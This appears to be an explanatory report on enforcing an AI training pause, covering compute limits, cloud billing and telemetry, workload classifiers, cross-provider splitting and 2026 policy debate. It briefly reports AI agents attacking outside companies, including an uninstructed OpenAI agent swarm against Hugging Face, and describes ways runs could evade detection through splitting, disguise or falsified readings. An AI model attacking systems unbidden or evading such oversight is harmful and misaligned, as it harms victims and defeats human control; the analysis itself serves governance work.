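# Enforcing an AI pause across cloud providers and jurisdictions

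## What an AI pause would restrict and who controls the computing power

An AI pause is a binding halt on training AI systems above a stated limit, for a set period or until agreed conditions are met. No government has ordered one. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months, which they did not do. The idea returned in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests and the leading developers reported that their models were doing a growing share of the work of building the next ones.

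Enforcing an AI pause would involve both the developers that train models and the cloud providers that rent out computing power. Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and many of those chips belong to cloud providers with data centres in many countries. No agency has ever stopped a training run across several clouds and borders, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from export controls on chips, proposed rules, draft agreements, theoretical models and precedents from other fields.

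### Pause and "pacing"

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about "pacing" AI, a milder measure than a pause. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction. (They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy.) By that definition, a pause is the most severe form of pacing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He means that companies should take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm the result. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

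Anthropic has voluntarily adopted two delays, which it can drop. It put off its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

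Pacing could also become law, but it would still differ from a pause in what it restricts. Amodei wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors. Under that rule alone, a developer could still start a training run of any size, as long as the newest model took no part in it. An inspector would have to find out which model wrote the code, whereas enforcing a pause requires finding out how big the run is, which the owner of the chips has at least some chance of measuring.

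### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, chips repeatedly run text or other data through the model, compare its output with a target and adjust the parameters. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A pause would stop training runs above the limit but not inference, so existing chatbots and coding tools would keep working.

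The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A common rule of thumb, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference costs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵. The training run equals some fifty billion such answers. (Many current models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only that part.)

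Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and might achieve 40 percent of that in a large run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 100,000 chips about a month, or 10,000 chips more than nine months. Newer chips reduce the time or the number of chips needed, but a run of this size still requires computing on an industrial scale.

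### Why a limit on compute

Advocates of a pause worry about what a model can do, and FLOP are only a proxy for that. Capability is hard to regulate directly because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, and a test of the finished model comes after the training run that a pause should prevent. Computing power ("compute") can be regulated earlier, because a developer has to plan it, pay for it and find the chips before the run begins. Compute also tracks capability reasonably well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute.

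Lawmakers already use training compute to set rules less restrictive than a pause. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 of 2025 covers models above 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties such as risk assessment and reporting above their thresholds. Neither bans training above them, so the laws are precedents for using compute thresholds but not for a pause.

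A limit fixed in FLOP also grows looser each year unless someone lowers it, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Copying makes this worse. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers gain from trailing a few months behind, because they can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A cap on large training runs would also leave automated AI research untouched, since agents that write code and propose experiments run on inference, and the experiments themselves may be small. The findings would have to wait for a permitted run before they could go into a larger model, but if the pause ended all at once, developers would have a stock of improvements ready to use.

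### Who holds the chips

The large public cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own chips that they use themselves and rent out. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius specialize in renting out AI chips. Some developers, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, have built their own clusters. Governments hold the rest, in national laboratories and publicly funded supercomputing centers, and China's state-owned telecom operators also run clouds.

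These groups overlap. Google trains its own models, rents chips to competitors and designs some of those chips. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, but it was also CoreWeave's biggest customer in 2024. Resellers rent capacity from one company and rent it out to another, and with each reseller in the chain, the owner of the chips knows less about who is using them.

The best public baseline for shares of AI computing power is a 2025 census by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, with data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and early 2025. Over those years, companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40 percent to about 80 percent, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The United States had about 75 percent, China about 15 percent, and all other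 countries together roughly 10 percent. These figures show only rough proportions, because the sample covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, Chinese owners disclose little, and companies have built a great deal since.

Licensing records give more recent information about China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted deliveries of the chip model concerned, so the approvals don't show how many chips are in place. Still, if most of them matched an H100, 880,000 chips could carry out several runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

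An American order would reach most of the world's AI computing power through a fairly small number of companies. But the remaining computing power would still be more than enough to train large models, so the order alone could not enforce a pause worldwide.

### One run under three legal systems

Suppose a developer incorporated in China rents chips from a provider headquartered in Singapore, and the chips are in a data center in Malaysia. China can order the developer to stop. Singapore has authority over the provider's management, contracts and customer records. Malaysia can inspect the data center and cut off its electricity. If one of the three orders a halt, the others may decline to help, and a developer that loses one site can look for a provider elsewhere. The United States also has leverage because the chips are American designs subject to its export controls.

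The combination is invented, but the trade behind it is real. Lau and colleagues describe a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, and they say the Commerce Department addressed it with an interim rule in November 2026. A week later, the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of firms under trade restrictions. Megaspeed had been accused of helping provide restricted chips to China. By then, Commerce agents had spent months on the case and had handed it to the Justice Department in late 2025. A training run that lasts a month or two could finish before an investigation like this one does.

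### The political position at the end of 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter does not call for a pause. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the developer Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that the effort works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

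Amodei's September essay went further and gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Antitrust law may hinder the agreement between developers. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators.

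Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorses the whole plan. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, objects in The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* that companies should not assess their own risks, and that a slowdown called by government would avoid the suspicion that the industry is trying to forestall regulation.

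President Trump rejected the call for an AI slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump told reporters whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026) argues in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI chiefly as a contest with China, and that Congress was too divided to act without him. China's state-run *Global Times* also criticized Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

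Washington instead produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. None of these measures limits the size or speed of training.

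Nothing compels the signatories to follow the accord, either. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former staff member of CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investment, notes that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly. According to PYMNTS, the accord carries no penalties and no duty to publish audit results. After a meeting on December 3, however, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

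The argument has since moved towards legislation. On November 30 Amodei proposed letting the government halt development of an individual model that has become too powerful to contain easily, but in the same essay he rejects a general halt. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

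Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, which made some AI law more likely. A pause could still fail if Trump vetoed it, because an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

### The case against a pause

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Advocates of a pause sometimes give the benefits too little weight. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a halt that delayed medical research would lead to similar deaths, though nobody could identify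 the victims.

The risk of China overtaking the United States can be partly measured. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. American restraint would deprive them of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they concern a slowdown. A full American halt of one to two years, with China free to continue, would last longer than both estimated gaps, or nearly as long as the larger one.

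Eli Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness, arguing that China has to take part. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. He and Amodei therefore disagree about how long safety work will take and whether an agreement with China is within reach. Domestic measures might achieve much of the risk reduction if Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough to reduce it greatly, but if Lifland is right, a pause limited to the United States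 would fail.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development exceed the costs, especially if governments regulate badly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they find good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but much weaker evidence on how far this will accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They would still prepare now, partly because the risks could be grave and partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce crude measures such as bans on new data centers. If pacing proves necessary, they would first define the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. Beyond that point, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

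A pause would have difficulty meeting the tests that Fist and colleagues set for any measure. A measure should restrict only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, but a limit in FLOP covers every large run, whatever its purpose. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, as a pause would if some governments ignored it. Nor should it create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse, which a register of who computes what, and where, could become. But a pause would also need much of what they recommend, including more expertise inside government and technology that lets mutually distrustful parties verify an agreement. Without such preparation, they warn, even their milder form of pacing will be impossible to carry out.

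## What one cloud provider can detect and what it misses

A cloud provider knows a good deal about a customer's work without reading the customer's code or data. It records how many chips each customer rents and for how long so it can bill them, and it monitors power and network traffic to keep the machines running. Enforcing an AI pause would depend on whether the provider can tell from these records that a customer is training a model above the limit.

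*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) was written when an American executive order, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It proposes four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the work matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules. Suspending an account is technically easy, since providers control the machines and already suspend accounts for other reasons, but it is harder to know which account to suspend.

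### The records and the FLOP estimate

Heim and colleagues drew on published privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers to find out what information the companies collect. The table summarizes their 2024 findings.

| Record | Examples | Did providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, payment data, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
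| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally can't see it |

The billing records are the most useful for a pause, because a customer who wants chips has to order them. They are enough for a rough estimate of how much computing a customer could have done:

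FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure, which for the H100 is 989 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second in the 16-bit number format. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is often 30 to 40 percent in a large training run because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The provider knows exactly how many chips a run uses and for how long, but it has to assume the chips' peak speed and utilization. Training in 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the H100's peak speed, and utilization varies between developers. Even careful estimates can differ a lot. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough for the run.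 A provider that had to report or stop runs near a legal limit would therefore need a margin for error.

Measurements can replace some of the assumptions. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and a provider can also measure how much data moves in and out of their memory. Power draw helps too, but it isn't strictly proportional to the number of operations, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip.

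Even a perfect measurement gives only the customer's total computing use, which is an upper limit on the size of any single training run. The same total could come from training one large model, training ten small ones, or running a chatbot with many users. To apply a pause, the provider also has to know what kind of work the chips were doing.

### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues call this step workload classification and begin with the size of the rental. Very few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network, and one who does is probably training a large model. A provider can ignore nearly all of its customers, because their rentals are too small or too short for a training run above the limit.

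The pattern of use helps a provider distinguish training from other workloads. Chips that train one model together work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and have little contact with the outside internet, while chips that serve a chatbot constantly receive requests from outside. Under one proposal, a provider would first record these patterns for known workloads on each type of cluster it offers, and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declarations with the classifier's results, and investigate doubtful cases.

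In 2024, there was little evidence that a cloud provider could identify AI workloads reliably. One classifier had reached 95 percent accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, but researchers had mostly produced workload data by running the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

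Two years later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a much broader test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran about 1,400 workloads, including training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded nine basic readings that the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds the classifier had not been trained on.

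The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the workloads that were not training. Because large training runs are rare, even a rate this low can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a provider checked 1,000 big rentals and only ten were training, it would find nearly all ten and also flag about 30 customers who had done nothing wrong. The provider could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer catching every run and a provider to prefer sparing its legitimate customers, so a law would have to specify who chooses the threshold.

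The largest tests used eight chips in one machine. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the training that used more than one chip, which is encouraging because every frontier run uses many chips. But nobody has published a comparable test on a cluster of thousands of chips, where a provider would also have to identify which machines belong to the same run.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to classify

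In pretraining, a model learns from a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and has become an important way to teach models to reason. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because the model changes with each adjustment, it must keep writing new answers throughout the run.

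When a model writes answers during reinforcement learning, it is doing inference. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), developers run this step on the same software they use to serve customers, and it can take up most of a training step's time. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it uses up to 70 percent of the computing resources when answers may be as long as 16,000 tokens. A provider that looked at such a run would mostly find chips doing inference.

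Writing the answers takes a much smaller share of the FLOP than of the time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the usual counts of two operations per parameter per token for writing the answers and six for learning from them. Some methods need another two to compare the results with an earlier version of the model. Writing therefore accounts for 20 to 25 percent of the operations. It takes so long because the chips spend most of that time waiting for their memory to deliver the parameters.

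This distorts the FLOP estimate. Suppose a run spends 70 percent of its chip time generating answers but does only a quarter of its operations in that time, and the chips reach 40 percent utilization during the rest. Average utilization over the whole run is then about 16 percent. A provider that assumed 40 percent throughout would estimate the run at two and a half times its real size, and might stop a run that was well within the limit.

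A law could also classify too little computation as training. If it counted only the computation that changes the model's parameters, it would leave out generating the answers the model learns from, which is a necessary part of reinforcement learning and takes most of the chip time. An AI pause that covers reinforcement learning should count that computation too. The provider would then have to know how the developer used the answers, and its own records don't contain that information. Answers generated for a customer and answers generated for training can look the same until the developer uses them.

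### Who holds the missing record

A provider can miss a large training run when the customer splits it across several providers. Each provider has an accurate record of its own share, but only the customer has the total. For example, a developer might pretrain a model with one provider and continue with reinforcement learning at another because of price or availability. Each part could fall below the limit even though the total exceeds it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed. A high rate shows that the customer could be working on a very large run, even if this provider supplies only a few weeks of it. That is a reason to investigate, but finding the total still requires pooled records from the other providers.

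Leading developers routinely use several providers. Amazon and Google were Anthropic's early suppliers, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that the company has since signed dozens of contracts with suppliers ranging from Microsoft and SpaceX to data center startups and former cryptocurrency miners. Anthropic's prospectus lists $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power and chips through 2045. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), an earlier filing showed that Anthropic had committed $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and might pay up to $84.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX, the parent company of xAI.

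OpenAI is in a similar position. It relied on Microsoft for its early growth, and by the end of 2025 it had also signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. The Indian Express notes that younger companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to get their computing power from others, whereas Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have the money and credit to build their own data centers.

Because of these contracts, no single supplier could certify that Anthropic was observing a pause. A regulator also couldn't treat the use of several clouds as a sign of evasion, because it would then have to suspect every large developer that rents chips. The contracts don't show that anyone splits a single training run between providers, since they cover inference as well as training and the amounts don't show how much goes to each. Anthropic uses Amazon's Rainier campus for both, according to Mint's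 *Explained*.

New cloud providers make detection harder. In August, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a cloud startup that had just launched (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). A scheme that covered only established clouds would have missed that capacity. A new provider also has no records of normal use to compare a customer's behavior against.

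When chips are rented through a reseller, the information needed to identify who ran a given workload may be split between two companies. The chips' owner can measure power and traffic, but its customer is the reseller. The reseller knows who is renting the chips, at least by name, but may not have access to the cluster's measurements. The two could identify the user by combining their records. With two or three resellers in a row, however, the name on record may be that of another intermediary. KYC checks are meant to deal with this, provided that they extend to the company that actually uses the chips.

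When a developer under restriction trains on its own cluster, it holds the missing record itself. Anthropic is moving in this direction too. EdexLive's *Anthropic plans $518 billion AI infrastructure spend as non-cancellable cloud commitments mount*, which relays a Reuters report on the earlier filing, describes a shift from relying only on clouds to dedicated data centers and directly leased chips. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own cloud provider and give it the same duties, which means it would report on itself.

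The classifiers are also less reliable when developers report their own readings. A cloud customer doesn't control the software that reads power and temperature from the chips, so the provider can trust those readings. A developer with its own data center controls that software and could submit false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need tamper-proof hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes the trustworthy measurements available from existing chips as limited.

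An inspector could instead measure the electric current a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. The recordings let them distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the developer can't simply make up its readings. But the method needs physical access to the chip and probably continuous monitoring on site, and nobody has shown that the result holds for other types of chip.

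A meter on the power supply of a whole data center would be far less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects training from a repeated rise and fall in power use. The chips compute together, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The frequency drifts when a chip overheats or slows down, so the method tracks it over time instead of looking for one fixed frequency. It found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

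The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same result. All the power data came from a simulation, so the method has not yet been shown to work in a real data center. Because the meter detects a rhythm in power use, it would also flag other work with a similar cycle.

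A provider outside the scheme has the same bills and meter readings as any other, but no authority can demand them. Detection technology doesn't help, because the provider may already know that a customer is training a large model and have no duty to tell anyone. Heim and colleagues conclude that their proposal depends on adoption by many countries, since developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight.

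### How many rentals make a large run

How much the several-provider gap matters depends on where the limit lies. Take a rental of 12 million TPP, a threshold that comes from United States export law. TPP (total processing performance) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rental therefore corresponds to about 758 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, it yields:

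758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

It would take five such rentals to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 43 to reach 10²⁶. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what the largest models of 2025 required, would take 215 rentals with about 163,000 chips in all.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Rentals of 12 million TPP for 90 days | H100 chips |
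|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 5 | 3,800 |
| 10²⁶ | 43 | 32,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 215 | 163,000 |

A company could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ by using a handful of medium-sized contracts, none of which would look unusual to its provider. Keeping one such rental for a full year comes to about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below the limit, so the records would have to be added up across months as well as across companies. To exceed a limit of 5 × 10²⁶, a developer would need more than 200 of these medium-sized contracts. Fewer, larger contracts would stand out in the providers' records.

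Splitting is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Chips in two places, 758 in each, can do the work of 1,516 together if they run separate jobs, but to train a single model they have to keep exchanging results, and the distance between them slows this down.

### What it costs to split one run across distant sites

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips processes a different part of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. All the groups then combine their results before any group continues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the chips in a training run like Meta's for Llama have to do this about every 6.2 seconds. The exchange takes less time than that on a fast network, but if it takes much longer, expensive chips sit idle. *Agora* (2026) adds that one slow or broken device can hold up all the others.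 Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model, even though the system was centralized.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 with the standard method over a home internet connection, with uploads of 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

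A training method called DiLoCo gets around this. Each site trains its own complete copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, and then exchanges only the accumulated changes with the other sites, often in compressed form. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model learns less from the same computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

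Applying the same curve to the rentals gives a loss close to a factor of three at around 200 sites, and matching a centralized run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly 800 rentals instead of 215. That estimate relies on experiments with far fewer sites and much smaller models, so it shows little more than the direction of the effect. At the lower limit, the loss is no real obstacle, because eight rentals total 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and are still worth more than 10²⁵ after the loss.

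The largest training runs over the public internet are far smaller than that. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest run of its kind, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and each contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of what one 12 million TPP rental yields in 90 days.

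| Run over the internet | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Shortfall from 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |

Covenant-72B performed respectably for its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did slightly worse on some tests of common sense. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. INTELLECT-1 gives a direct measure of lost time. Its sites alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronizing, which left the chips waiting for about 16 percent of the run.

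Large companies have better connections. Google's researchers developed a version of DiLoCo that keeps a slow or broken site from delaying the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that it performed comparably to standard training across several model sizes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in one test, a model with 12 billion parameters trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and matched training in a single data center. This is closer than Covenant-72B to what a developer with several commercial clouds could do, but success with a model this small doesn't guarantee that the method would work at a trillion parameters.

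Frontier runs already extend over several buildings and sites. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, write in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) that training on tens of thousands of chips now spans multiple data centers. Traffic from a distant site can collide with local traffic when it arrives. Their remedy shortened a training step by up to 14 percent in simulations and on a prototype, which suggests roughly how much time is lost to collisions. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated two sites with up to 8,192 chips and found that the best distance between them was 10 to 100 kilometers.

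*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large cloud company that links its own clusters and a community that pools its machines online. The company owns or operates all its sites and can add up its own records, so spreading a run across them does little to weaken a pause. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. In a community run, nobody has the complete billing record. The known community runs are public because they have to recruit participants, but there may be no company that a regulator could order to stop.

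Community runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organizers would have to gather an enormous number of chips, and it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Its comparison with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, suggests that a network of that size could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore come within reach of people who never rent a large cluster, while one of 5 × 10²⁶ is safer for now.

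Reinforcement learning is much easier to split between sites than pretraining. The machines that generate answers only need to receive new parameters occasionally and send back text, and they can keep working with parameters that are a few steps old. INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run over the internet, drew on more than 800 machines, and its inference network used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. *TensorHub* (2026) describes the commercial equivalent, with training in one data center and answers generated in another that has spare inference chips. With a standard method, each chip at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters, while TensorHub's own method came close to the speed of a single site. If the two data centers belonged to different providers, one would have a record of a fairly small training job and the other a record of what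 looked like ordinary inference, with only the customer's name connecting them.

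## Registering data centers and identifying their customers

An authority can use a customer's name to connect two providers' records only if it knows that both data centers exist and both providers recorded the same, true name. Meeting these conditions takes five steps: listing every data center above a certain size, recording which chips each one holds and who owns them, verifying the identity of each large customer, finding out who owns that customer, and identifying the final user when the customer resells what it has rented.

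No government is known to have done all of this for AI computing. Malaysia is planning part of a register, the US Commerce Department proposed customer checks in 2024 but apparently never finalized them, and two researchers have designed a scheme modeled on banking law. All three plans were made for other purposes, mainly export control and fighting computer crime, so they would need changes before they could support a pause.

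### Which data centers to list

The simplest size limit is electrical power, because the power company already knows how much each site can draw. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. They consider that capacity enough for a large training run. Only a minority of those sites held AI chips, and companies have built more since. Even so, an ordinary government agency could manage a list of that length.

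Whether 10 megawatts is the right threshold for the register depends on the largest run the pause allows. If one H100, with its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, a 10-megawatt site can run about 7,000 of them. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, they perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the pause forbids runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the register has to include sites down to about 5 megawatts, or a developer could break the pause at a single unregistered site. If the limit is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 90-day run takes roughly 230 megawatts, and a developer would have to spread it over at least 23 sites to avoid the register.

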